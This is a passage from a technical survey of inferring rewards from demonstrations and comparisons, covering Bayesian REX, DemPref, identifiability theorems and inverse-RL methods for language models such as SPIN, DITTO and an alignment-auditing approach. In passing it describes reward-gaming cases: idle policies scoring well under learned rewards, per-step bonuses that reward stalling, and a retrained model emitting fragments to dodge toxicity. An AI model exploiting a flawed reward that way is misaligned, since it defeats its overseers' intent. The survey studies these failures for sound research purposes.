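Bayesian REX beat the best demonstration in every game tested. This is possible because a ranking contains information about what distinguishes better play from worse, and an agent can extend those differences beyond the best demonstration. The usual model of demonstrations instead treats poor play as evidence of what the player wants. However, the preference labels in this test came from the true game scores, so they contained none of the mistakes people make.

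The likelihood gives the probability of the labels given the recordings, so it leaves out what the recordings reveal about the person who made them. Brown and colleagues measured the effect of this omission in small random grids where standard Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning was feasible. The standard method did much better with more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking, even though they gave Bayesian REX artificial comparisons that ranked each demonstration above random behaviour. Bayesian REX always did better when the demonstrations were flawed but ranked.

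The formula also treats the 66 labels as independent judgements. A ranking of 12 recordings can hold at most $\log_2(12!) \approx 29$ bits, so if the labels come from a single ranking, the posterior may be too narrow.

The posterior allows a learner to check a policy before using it. Brown and colleagues calculated the return of several policies under each sampled reward and reported the mean and the 5th percentile. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acts survives until the emulator stops after about 100,000 steps. It scores 0, but its mean predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained agents. The problem was visible in the 5th percentile, which was −1,557 for the idle policy and 31.5 for the agent.

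In Breakout, the same safety check was misleading at first. A policy that never releases the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, higher than the 0.5 of the weakest agent that played. An agent whose true score was 401 had a 5th percentile of −370, probably because none of the ranked recordings came close to playing that well. The researchers corrected this by adding one recording of the idle policy, ranked below all the others, and one of the good agent, ranked above them. The idle policy's 5th percentile fell to −13.5, and the good agent's rose to 289.

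### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

A learner can use both kinds of data by multiplying their likelihoods, each with its own choice set. After the cyclist demonstrates the park, "green" has a probability of 0.73. If she then says she prefers the park to the road, the odds rise from 2.7 to $2.7 \times 3.3 = 8.9$, and the probability rises to 0.90.

*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, 2019) introduced DemPref for robots. The method uses a few demonstrations to form a rough distribution over rewards, then chooses comparisons to refine it. It combines the two because good demonstrations are hard to give with a robot arm, and learning a reward with many dimensions from yes-or-no answers is slow. In the later version by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot stops asking questions when even the best remaining one would take more effort from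 the person than its expected information is worth.

In simulations of driving, landing a spacecraft and moving a robot arm, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons worked as well as 30, 35 and 20 comparisons alone, respectively. Using three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning on the robot arm, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of giving good demonstrations there. Another possible cause is that their printed formula for the starting distribution leaves out $Z(\theta)$, an error that each further demonstration repeats. The error is small because they limit the size of the weights and set $\beta$ to only 0.02 for demonstrations, and later comparisons can correct it.

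They also tested the method with 15 people and a real robot arm that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Each person trained the arm once with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, using five demonstrations, and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The participants judged that the arm did the task better with DemPref, and they preferred to use that system again. In many cases, the arm trained only on demonstrations never reached for the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. Many participants struggled to steer the arm with a keyboard, so the study partly measured how hard it was to demonstrate with that interface. Participants didn't rate DemPref as easier to use, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question.

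Bıyık and colleagues also offer a proof that asking for demonstrations first yields at least as much information as asking for them last. The demonstration is equally informative either way, but a robot that has already seen it can choose better questions. This argument works for one question, but for a series, the proof also requires that choosing the best next question at each step produce the best series. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that this greedy strategy isn't guaranteed to do so.

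Jeon and colleagues let the learner choose which type of feedback to request in 25-by-25 grids, with simulated people who never made mistakes. It chose demonstrations early and comparisons later. Demonstrations alone narrowed down the possible rewards quickly but then stopped helping, whereas comparisons were slower and eventually more precise. A perfect demonstrator reveals only which trajectory is best. If one reward assigns 2, 1 and 0 to the park, canal and road, and another assigns 2, 0 and 1, a perfect rider takes the park every evening under both. The learner can tell the two rewards apart only by asking the rider to compare the canal with the road.

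This result doesn't extend to people who demonstrate badly. Ghosal and colleagues found that collecting demonstrations before comparisons is not always best, since a noisy person's comparisons can be more informative from the start. People may also be noisier in one type of feedback than in another, so the learner may need a different $\beta$ for each. The proof about the order of questions is compatible with Ghosal and colleagues' finding, because it assumes that the robot will get the demonstrations anyway and covers only their timing.

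### Constants and unequal lengths

Some rewards give the same probabilities to everything the learner could observe, so no amount of data can tell them apart. For example, adding 100 to the total reward of every route changes none of these probabilities, because the increase cancels.

If the learner instead adds a constant $c$ to the reward for every step, the total reward of an $n$-step trajectory changes by $cn$. This change still cancels, but only if all the trajectories have the same length. Suppose the park and canal routes take six steps and the road takes four. The table shows how the choice probabilities change when $c = -1$, with $\beta = 1$ and no discounting.

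| Route | Steps | Original reward | Probability | Reward with $c = -1$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 6 | 2 | 0.67 | −4 | 0.42 |
| Canal | 6 | 1 | 0.24 | −5 | 0.16 |
| Road | 4 | 0 | 0.09 | −4 | 0.42 |

Her choices can therefore reveal $c$, but only because the routes differ in length. If the clips in each comparison are equally long, the data contain no evidence about $c$, and its value comes entirely from the prior. That value matters once an agent can control how long a task lasts, because a positive $c$ rewards it for stalling.

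Comparing recordings of different lengths can also distort the learned reward. In Beam Rider, better agents survived longer, so Brown and colleagues suspected that a learned reward might include a small bonus for every step. An idle policy that lasts 100,000 steps would collect this bonus far more often than any agent that plays the game.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious family of changes, called potential shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for every step from $s$ to $s'$. Over a trajectory of $n$ steps, the additions are

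$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n \Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each middle state contributes once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last states remain.

The cyclist's original ride from the office through the park to home has a total reward of 7.2 at $\gamma = 0.9$. If $\Phi$ is 5 for the park and 0 elsewhere, entering the park adds $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$, and leaving it subtracts 5 one step later, which discounting reduces to 4.5. The total is still 7.2. Someone reading the new reward might conclude that she loves entering the park and hates leaving it, although it predicts the same rides as the old one.

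In Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, this kind of calculation leads to exact descriptions of what each type of data leaves undetermined. They assume unlimited data, a correct choice model and a known $\beta$. Whether shaping cancels depends on which trajectories share a normaliser:

- **Same start.** The term $-\Phi(s_0)$ is equal for all the options and cancels. A demonstrator can't choose where she starts, so demonstrations never reveal it.
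- **Different starts.** If a person compares a ride from the office with a ride from a gym, the difference in reward shifts by $\Phi(\text{gym}) - \Phi(\text{office})$. Her answers can reveal the shift unless the two numbers are equal.
- **Different ends.** Suppose she compares a clip that stops in the park with one that stops on the road. The extra 4.5 for entering the park now has nothing to offset it, and at $\beta = 1$ the probability that she prefers the park clip rises from 94% to 99.9%. This assumes that she judges only what happens within the clips.

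The effect of the end state also fades when trajectories are long, since $0.9^{50}$ is about 0.005. Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) use these cancellations in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* to avoid repeating a computationally demanding likelihood calculation for equivalent rewards. For each reward, they calculate how probable the demonstration is within a small random set of trajectories that have the same start and length. Two rewards that differ only by shaping get the same result if the trajectories also share an end state or are long enough. $Z(\theta)$ cancels in this calculation, but the result isn't an estimate of the likelihood, because the set may leave out most of what the person could have done. They use it only to judge which rewards are similar.

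### Uncertain outcomes and the scale of the reward

Demonstrations also fail to reveal some changes in reward when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the rider's reward rises by 1 whenever she finds the park gate open and falls by 9 on the one evening in ten when the warden has locked it. The average change from heading for the park is $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 9 = 0$, so her choices at the office stay the same. Comparisons can reveal the change because she can compare an evening when she got in with one when the warden turned her away and say which was better.

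Noise helps reveal the scale of the reward. A person who never errs prefers the park to the road every time, whether the difference in reward is 2 or 5. At $\beta = 1$, a noisy person prefers it 88% of the time if the difference is 2 and 99.3% of the time if it is 5. With enough answers and a known $\beta$, the learner can infer the size of the difference from how often she errs. Skalse and colleagues caution that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal it.

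The sizes of the rewards matter when outcomes are uncertain. Rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0 for the park, canal and road give the same order as rewards of 2, 0.5 and 0. But an even gamble between the park and the road is worth 1 on average, which is worse than the canal under the first set of rewards and better under the second. The learner therefore can't determine which policy is best here from error-free comparisons between single trajectories, however many it collects.

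The table shows which changes to a reward could be detected with unlimited data, according to theorems by Skalse and colleagues. A fragment is a stretch of a trajectory that can start and end at any point.

| Change to the reward | Noisy demonstrations | Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Noisy comparisons of fragments | Error-free comparisons of fragments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state | No | No | Yes | Yes |
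| Shaping with different $\Phi$ at different starting states | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving reward between possible next states, with the same average | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Doubling every reward | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In this idealised setting, noisy comparisons of whole trajectories reveal everything that demonstrations do and more. The theorems assume that the person has judged every pair of trajectories often enough to reveal exact probabilities. Real data are limited, so demonstrations are still useful because a single one can rule out many rewards at once. Skalse and colleagues leave open how much a data set of realistic size can reveal.

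The reward differences in the table that demonstrations cannot reveal don't matter if the learner only wants the best policy for the same environment, since neither shaping nor moving reward between next states changes which actions are best. They can matter when the environment changes, because two rewards that no demonstration could separate before may then have different best actions. If the warden starts locking the gate every second evening, the hidden bonus and penalty no longer cancel out, and they change the average reward for heading for the park by $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 9 = -4$. Heading for the park has a Q-value of 5.85 without the bonus and penalty, which is still higher than the road's 4.5, but including them lowers it to 1.85, so she should take the road.

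Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen for any reward and any change in the transitions. Dividing the reward differently among next states can give the affected actions any average reward in the new environment while keeping all behaviour in the old one the same. The result requires a reward that can depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. It also suggests collecting demonstrations in more than one environment as a remedy. For example, a rider who keeps heading for the park under the new schedule probably doesn't strongly dislike finding the gate locked. The onlooker could not have learned this from any number of rides under the old schedule.

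## Demonstrations as evidence about rewards for language models

An email is a demonstration in the same sense as a ride home, because its author could have written something else. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) model text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). Each token is added to the end of the text, so the state and action fully determine the next state. A trajectory is a prompt $x$ followed by a complete answer $y$.

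Developers mostly use written examples for supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each demonstrated token given the text before it. Sun and van der Schaar point out that this is behavioural cloning. To infer a reward instead, a learner has to account for the other texts the author could have written.

### Why nobody can add up all the answers

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, the choice set has $50{,}000^{100}$, or about $10^{470}$, members. The backward recursion that made such sums feasible on a grid doesn't help, because the state is the whole text so far, and two texts that begin differently never reach the same state.

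A language model does contain a normaliser, but for something else. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, write the probability of an answer with $m$ tokens as

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}),$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the tokens before the $j$th. The model computes each factor with a softmax: it gives every token in the vocabulary a score, takes exponentials and divides by their sum. A 100-token answer needs 100 such sums of 50,000 terms, and the probabilities of all complete answers then add up to 1 automatically.

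These sums normalise the model's policy for writing text, but they don't provide $Z$ for a reward proposed for whole answers. Suppose there are only four answers, two beginning with "Hi" and two with "Dear". One of the "Hi" answers has a reward of 3 and the others have 0. At $\beta = 1$, a noisy-rational writer begins with "Hi" with probability $(e^3 + 1)/(e^3 + 3) = 0.91$. A softmax over the first token gives this figure only if the score for "Hi" is $\log(e^3 + 1) = 3.05$ and the score for "Dear" is $\log 2 = 0.69$. Those scores are soft Q-values, and computing them still requires the hard sum over every continuation.

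The reward $\log p(y \mid x)$ is already normalised, but it scores answers only by how likely the model is to write them.

### A reward measured from a reference model

Most of the methods below begin with a reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$, usually the language model before the current round of training, and let the reward tilt it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta r(x, y))}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,\exp(\beta r(x, y')).$$

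The reference model already accounts for people writing grammatical sentences, so the reward only has to account for how the demonstrations differ from what that model predicts, as in relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

The same formula solves a standard training problem. Developers often train a model to maximise its average reward minus $1/\beta$ times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference, which keeps the model from drifting too far. Writing $p^*$ for the tilted distribution and substituting for $r$ gives

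$$\mathbb{E}_p[r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{\beta} \log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{KL}(p \,\|\, p^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $p$, and it is zero when $p = p^*$. *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) traces this solution to Ziebart's thesis. In this setting, $\beta$ sets how strongly the model is penalised for departing from the reference, which need not match how carefully any person writes.

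To fit the parameters $\theta$ of the reward, take the logarithm of the tilted formula, $\log p_{\text{ref}} + \beta r - \log Z$, and differentiate. The reference doesn't depend on $\theta$, and the gradient of $\log Z$ is again an average over what the model would produce, so

$$\nabla \log p(y \mid x) = \beta \left( \nabla r(x, y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim p}[\nabla r(x, y')] \right).$$

The learner raises the reward of demonstrated answers and lowers the reward of answers sampled from the model. This is the earlier feature-matching gradient with $\nabla r$ in place of the features. The samples stand in for the $10^{470}$ unchosen answers, but they must come from the tilted model, which changes whenever the reward does.

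Suppose the cyclist emails the council about the park gate, and every email is formal, friendly or blunt. The table gives the gradient for each kind at $\beta = 1$, when the reward is a separate number for each kind.

| Email | Reference model | Her emails | Gradient at zero reward | Fitted reward | Gradient there, fresh samples | Gradient there, old samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 70% | 10% | −0.6 | −1.95 | 0 | −0.6 |
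| Friendly | 20% | 30% | +0.1 | 0.41 | 0 | +0.1 |
| Blunt | 10% | 60% | +0.5 | 1.79 | 0 | +0.5 |

Learning stops when the tilted model produces each kind of text as often as the demonstrator does, provided that fresh samples are drawn from the current tilted model. If the samples come from the original reference model instead, learning never stops, as with the learner who left out $Z$.

There is also a way to avoid $Z$ altogether. Take one of her answers, $y$, and one sample from the reference model, $y'$, and shuffle them. The probability that $y$ is the one she wrote is

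$$\frac{p(y)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y')}{p(y)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y') + p(y')\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta\,[r(y) - r(y')])},$$

because $Z$ and the reference probabilities cancel. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, although nobody has said which text is better. If one email is blunt and the other formal, the blunt one is hers with probability 0.98.

### Self-play fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues built self-play fine-tuning, or SPIN, on such pairs. In each round, the current model $p_t$ answers every prompt in a set of demonstrations. A copy with parameters $\theta$ then trains to tell the demonstrated answer $y$ from the model's own answer $y'$, by minimising

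$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{p_\theta(y' \mid x)}{p_t(y' \mid x)} \right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}.$$

Solving the tilted formula for $r$ with $\lambda = 1/\beta$ shows that each logarithm times $\lambda$ is a reward, up to a term in $\log Z(x)$ that cancels between the two answers. The copy therefore defines both the reward and the new policy, and it generates the answers for the next round. The loss has the same form as that of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train a model on human comparisons, but SPIN's rejected answers come from the model and nobody has judged them.

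Chen and colleagues prove that, in the ideal case, the next model is proportional to $p_t \times (p_{\text{data}}/p_t)^{1/\lambda}$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of demonstrated answers. With $\lambda = 1$, the email model would match the cyclist after one round. With $\lambda = 2$, its share of formal emails would fall from 70% to about 35%, then to about 20%, gradually approaching her 10%. Supervised fine-tuning has the same target, so any advantage of SPIN must come from how it uses limited data. Chen and colleagues accept that the demonstrations limit how well the model can perform.

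The experiments started from a version of Mistral 7B, an open model, that had already had supervised fine-tuning on about 200,000 dialogues. SPIN reused 50,000 of the prompts. Over four rounds, the average score on six public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with 2.66 points gained in the first round and 1.32 in the second. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation, the score rose from 5.94 to 6.78. More epochs of supervised fine-tuning added less than one point to the benchmark average. After one round, SPIN matched a DPO model trained on 62,000 extra comparisons, and after two it scored higher. The paper calls its demonstrations human, but OpenAI's models generated the dialogues, so the results don't show how well the method learns from people.

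### Learning from a handful of texts

DITTO, a method from Shaikh and colleagues, is designed for one person who supplies fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts with brief supervised fine-tuning, then repeatedly samples new answers from the model. Of the training pairs, 70% rank a demonstration above a current sample, 20% rank a demonstration above an older sample, and 10% rank a newer sample above an older one, on the assumption that the model has been improving. DITTO trains on all the pairs with the DPO loss and keeps the reference model fixed.

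The researchers trained a separate Mistral 7B model for each of 20 authors, using seven texts by that author. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts was closer to the author's writing. The table gives average win rates against the other methods.

| Method | Emails and blogs | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
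| GPT-4, with the same texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |

In tests on the emails and blogs, DITTO won 70.1% of comparisons. Its win rate fell to 57.3% when the researchers drew all the samples at the start, which fits the gradient if stale samples misrepresent what the model would now write. However, removing the older samples also lowered the win rate, to 63.6%, although the exact gradient doesn't include them. Shaikh and colleagues argue that lowering the probability of only the current model's answers leads to overfitting when demonstrations are scarce.

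Updating the reference model each round, as SPIN does, was worst of all, at 45.8%. SPIN's target is the demonstrated distribution, and with seven texts a model that matched it exactly could only recite them. With a fixed reference, the pairs no longer match the shuffled-pair formula, because the samples and the reference come from different models. If we consider only demonstrations against current samples, training balances where

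$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1/(1+\beta)}\; p_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(1+\beta)}.$$

For the cyclist's emails at $\beta = 1$, this gives 35% formal, 32% friendly and 32% blunt, a compromise between her style and the reference model's. That compromise is a useful safeguard with only seven demonstrations, but it becomes a flaw when there are many.

Shaikh and colleagues also recruited 16 people, many of them PhD students, who each wrote or edited four emails and then chose blindly between outputs for new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, supervised fine-tuning 55.5%, GPT-4 with the participant's own examples 51.6%, and GPT-4 with a prompt the participant had refined 46.9%. This is better evidence than the author tests because the judges were the people whose preferences the model was meant to learn.

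A smaller test compared demonstrations with preference labels on pairs of outputs. One of the researchers gave four demonstrations and labelled 500 pairs of outputs from the original model. Training on the 500 labels never came close to DITTO with four demonstrations, because both outputs in a pair were usually far from what the researcher wanted. Sampling the pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations helped, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 labels. The difference is large, but the test involved only one person.

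### When the reward learns who wrote the text

A classifier that separates demonstrations from samples can use any difference between them. If GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations and a much smaller model wrote the samples, a favourite verb or formatting habit may distinguish the two better than answer quality does. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a model trained on a reward from such a classifier would learn those habits.

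They avoid this by leaving the demonstrations out of the classifier's training data. They first fine-tune the small model on the demonstrations, then train the classifier to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. The two models' answers are similar in most respects, so the differences should mainly reflect what the fine-tuned model learned from the demonstrations. The classifier's log-odds serve as the reward.

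A perfect classifier would output $\log(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{original}})$, which anyone could calculate directly from the two models. Any benefit of training a classifier must therefore come from its imperfections, such as ignoring small differences between the models and keeping the broad ones.

The researchers had GPT-4 write 25,600 harmless answers for GPT-2 to learn from and 42,700 helpful ones for Gemma 2B. At test time, they sampled many answers from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. GPT-4 judged these selected answers against the fine-tuned model's ordinary ones, preferring the selected answers in 68% of harmlessness comparisons and 93% of helpfulness comparisons, and the ordinary ones in 18% and 3%. The selected answers beat those chosen by a reward model trained on human comparisons by 42% to 23% on harmlessness, but lost by 32% to 38% on helpfulness.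 Because GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, it may have favoured answers that resembled its own.

More recent methods again contrast demonstrations with samples, but keep refitting the reward as the model changes. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) do this with PARED in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. To guard against irrelevant cues, they give the classifier only eight properties of an answer: another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness, its length, and the proportions of several topics. Readers can then see which of these properties the reward favours.

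The main test used a Qwen model with three billion parameters and 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 68.4–75.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 75.7–81.9 |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% | 70.4–77.0 |
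| Fine-tuning, then DPO with the model's saved samples as rejected answers | 82.0% | 78.9–84.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 83.0–88.2 |

The method in the DPO row is designed much like SPIN and DITTO but never refreshes its samples. PARED did better than DPO, though the intervals overlap slightly. It also beat direct maximisation of the two quality scores, which made the fine-tuned model worse. The demonstrations evidently contained information about how much of each property to aim for. But PARED did worse than fine-tuning alone when the model was not fine-tuned first.

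Another result suggests that Sun and van der Schaar's worry still applies. In a separate test with a larger model, the classifiers scored a demonstration higher than a sample 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when they picked the best of 16 samples, the pick beat a random sample in only 58% of untied comparisons. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 samples were too alike for selection to help much. Another possible explanation is that the classifiers had mostly learned to tell one writer from another, which is little use for ranking texts by the same writer.

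Wiliński and colleagues list other successors. RARO (2025) trains a model and a critic together on pairs of expert and model answers, and VARL (2026) combines a refitted classifier with rewards that a program can check. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the reward models separate from the policy and scales each update to the difficulty of the task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) had reviewed the field by mid-2025.

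### A posterior over the reward of each token

All of these methods return a single reward or policy. In *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2024) apply AVRIL, the fast variational method described earlier, to text. Their method, AVA, instead outputs a posterior mean and standard deviation for the reward at every token, given the text so far.

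AVA avoids the sum over whole answers by using the action-level choice model. Its softmax runs over the Q-values of the possible next tokens. For each demonstrated token, training maximises

$$\log \text{softmax}(Q)_{y_{t+1}} - \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, \text{prior}) + \lambda \log q_t(Q_t - \gamma Q_{t+1}),$$

where $q_t$ is the Gaussian over the reward for adding that token, $Q_t$ is the token's Q-value, and $Q_{t+1}$ is the Q-value of the next demonstrated token. The leading term alone is supervised fine-tuning. The last term ties the reward to the drop in Q-value from one token to the next, which is how the demonstrations inform the reward.

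Cai and colleagues measured how often the method gave preferred answers a higher reward than rejected ones, and they also measured win rates. On summaries with GPT-2, a version trained only on the preferred answers reached 62.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for a Bradley–Terry model trained on both answers in each pair. This result needs caution because five of the six accuracies printed for that version are identical to those of another version that used the rejected answers. When the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model directly on demonstrations, it beat supervised fine-tuning by 58% to 35% on general instructions and by 47% to 43% on mathematics.

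Neither kind of check tests the posterior's spread. The reinforcement learning stage uses only the mean reward, so the standard deviations could be far too small without affecting the model it trains. They may be, because AVRIL's intervals were much too narrow on small grids.

### A posterior over what a model was trained to do

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat the language model itself as the demonstrator and try to infer the reward it was trained on. They tested this inference on models whose training reward they had chosen. They trained several small models to avoid text that a toxicity classifier scored highly, using reinforcement learning with a penalty for diverging from the reference model. For each prompt, they then paired a 20-token continuation by the trained model with one by the model before training.

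The inferred reward is $\theta \cdot \phi(y)$, where $\phi(y)$ is a list of features that a frozen language model computes from the text. The posterior over the weights $\theta$ uses a Gaussian prior, a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a Gaussian approximation that treats the weights as independent. The shuffled-pair formula justifies this likelihood even though nobody compared the paired texts. If training started from the reference model and reached its optimum, this likelihood is the probability that the trained model wrote a given one of the two texts.

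The researchers knew the true reward, so they could check the result. The mean inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text by 1.3 standard deviations for a model with one billion parameters and by 1.8 for one with eight billion. The predicted probabilities for pairs also matched the observed frequencies well.

Two of the other checks are weaker than they look. In the first, Bou and colleagues added the data in five rounds, using each posterior as the next prior, and took the shrinking posterior as evidence that ambiguity was falling. They proposed that an expanding posterior would indicate a wrong model. But with this likelihood, every pair adds curvature or leaves it unchanged, so the best-fitting Gaussian can't widen, whether or not the reward model is right. In the second, the variance of a text's reward had a correlation of 0.989 with the text's distance from the training data.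 With independent weights, that variance is $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 \phi_i(y)^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$. Both the variance and the distance grow with the size of the features almost by definition.

The most convincing check was to retrain the original model on the posterior mean. Toxicity fell about as much with the reward from any of rounds two to five as with the true reward. When trained on the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit.And....". More data clearly improved the estimate, although this test again used only the mean. On a second objective, helpfulness, the inferred reward was higher for the trained model's answer 73% of the time.

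An auditor of someone else's model would need access to the version from before training, and the pairs would reveal only what training changed. Any tendency that both versions shared would cancel, as the reference probabilities do. The auditor could also retrain the original model on the inferred reward, but would have no run on the true reward for comparison.

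## When the assumed alternatives are wrong

Every normaliser so far has summed over a choice set that the modeller supplied. This is safe for a pairwise comparison, because the learner picked the two options and showed them to the person. But nobody observes the choice set of a demonstration, so the learner has to guess it.

Economists face the same problem with purchases. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019) gives two reasons why choice sets go unobserved. The set may be a fact that nobody recorded, such as which colleges admitted a student, or it may exist only in the person's head, because nobody shopping for a computer considers every model on sale. If a person could have taken any feasible option, her choice reveals that she prefers it to all the others, but if she had only one option, it reveals nothing about her preferences.

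The guess can change the conclusions a great deal. In data on car insurance, Barseghyan and colleagues found that more than three in four households had chosen a deductible (the part of a claim that the customer pays) that their model could explain only if the household had not considered all the available deductibles. Some earlier studies had reported implausibly strong risk aversion, but with limited choice sets, low risk aversion was enough to explain the data. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019) estimates the share of the market that each of five brands would have if every buyer considered all of them. In one market, dropping the assumption that the choice sets were known raised a brand's estimated share from 17% to 50%, which moved it from fourth place to first.

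### A cup that the user cannot hold level

*I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives the example of a woman who wants to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. She steers the arm with a joystick, which makes its many joints hard to coordinate, and even her best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. The robot assigns equal probability to two opposite rewards, one for keeping the cup level and one for spilling.

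Suppose the "level" reward is minus the number of quarter-cups spilled, the "spill" reward is plus that number, and $\beta = 1$. The robot assumes that she could have spilled any number of quarters, from none to all four. Under "level", her demonstration scores −3 and the normaliser is $1 + e^{-1} + e^{-2} + e^{-3} + e^{-4} = 1.57$, so its probability is 0.03. Under "spill", it scores 3 and the normaliser is 85.8, so its probability is 0.23. The robot infers that she probably wants to spill. In fact, she could only choose between spilling three quarters and spilling everything, and she chose the smaller spill.

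| What the robot assumes she could have spilled | "Level" after one demonstration | "Level" after five |
|---|---|---|
| Any amount | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| Three quarters or everything (the truth) | 0.73 | 0.993 |
| Only what she did spill | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More data makes the first robot worse, because the robot makes the same mistake with each demonstration. Lowering $\beta$, the usual way to allow for human error, makes it less certain but leaves "spill" ahead, because the odds after one demonstration are $e^{2\beta}$ to 1 in favour of "spill". The noisy-rational model allows for mistakes that fall at random around the best options, but this woman's options were limited in one direction.

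### Five kinds of mismatch

Demonstrators can also be limited by what they notice. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapper is the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper, larger packet will infer that she likes flashy wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

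They classify such errors by two properties: how the robot's assumed set compares with the human's real one, and whether the human could show the best option in the two sets combined. If the human does something outside the robot's set, the robot can detect that its assumptions are wrong and fall back on a safe policy, so the classification covers only cases where the choice lies in both sets. This leaves five classes. A sixth is impossible because a robot's set that lies inside the human's cannot contain a better option that the human lacks.

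They tested each class in four 20-by-20 grids with patches of lava. The agent starts in one corner, and an episode ends when it reaches the goal in the opposite corner or after 35 steps. The goal is worth 2, and the robot has to infer the weights on lava and on each step. The researchers listed every trajectory that is optimal for at least one candidate reward, then drew six random pairs of choice sets per class in each grid, or 24 cases per class. The simulated human always picked the best trajectory in her set. The robot inferred the weights with the noisy-rational formula and planned for their posterior mean.

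Regret here means the return the robot loses, under the true reward, by using its assumed set of alternatives instead of the human's real one. It is negative when the wrong set happens to produce a better policy.

| Class | The robot's set | Could the human show the best option? | Mean regret | Usual error in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Lies inside the human's | Yes | 0.04 | Too confident |
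| A2 | Contains the human's | Yes | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
| A3 | Overlaps the human's | Yes | −0.001 | Too confident |
| B2 | Contains the human's | No | 0.23 | Not confident enough |
| B3 | Overlaps the human's | No | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set usually left the policy about as good as before. The high mean in B3 comes from a few of its 24 cases, and the worst, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for half of it. The study is therefore good evidence that B3 can lead to very high regret, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

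In a fifth grid, the researchers replaced the random sets with sets based on a bias that a real person might have. The human considered only paths that end at the goal, since "goal" suggests an end, whereas the robot treated the goal as one feature among several. The robot's set also included a path that avoids the lava but doesn't finish at the goal. Every path the human considered crossed some lava, so her best demonstration did too, and the robot assumed she could have chosen the path without lava. Wrongly including that one trajectory produced a regret of 0.67.

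### When errors cancel on average

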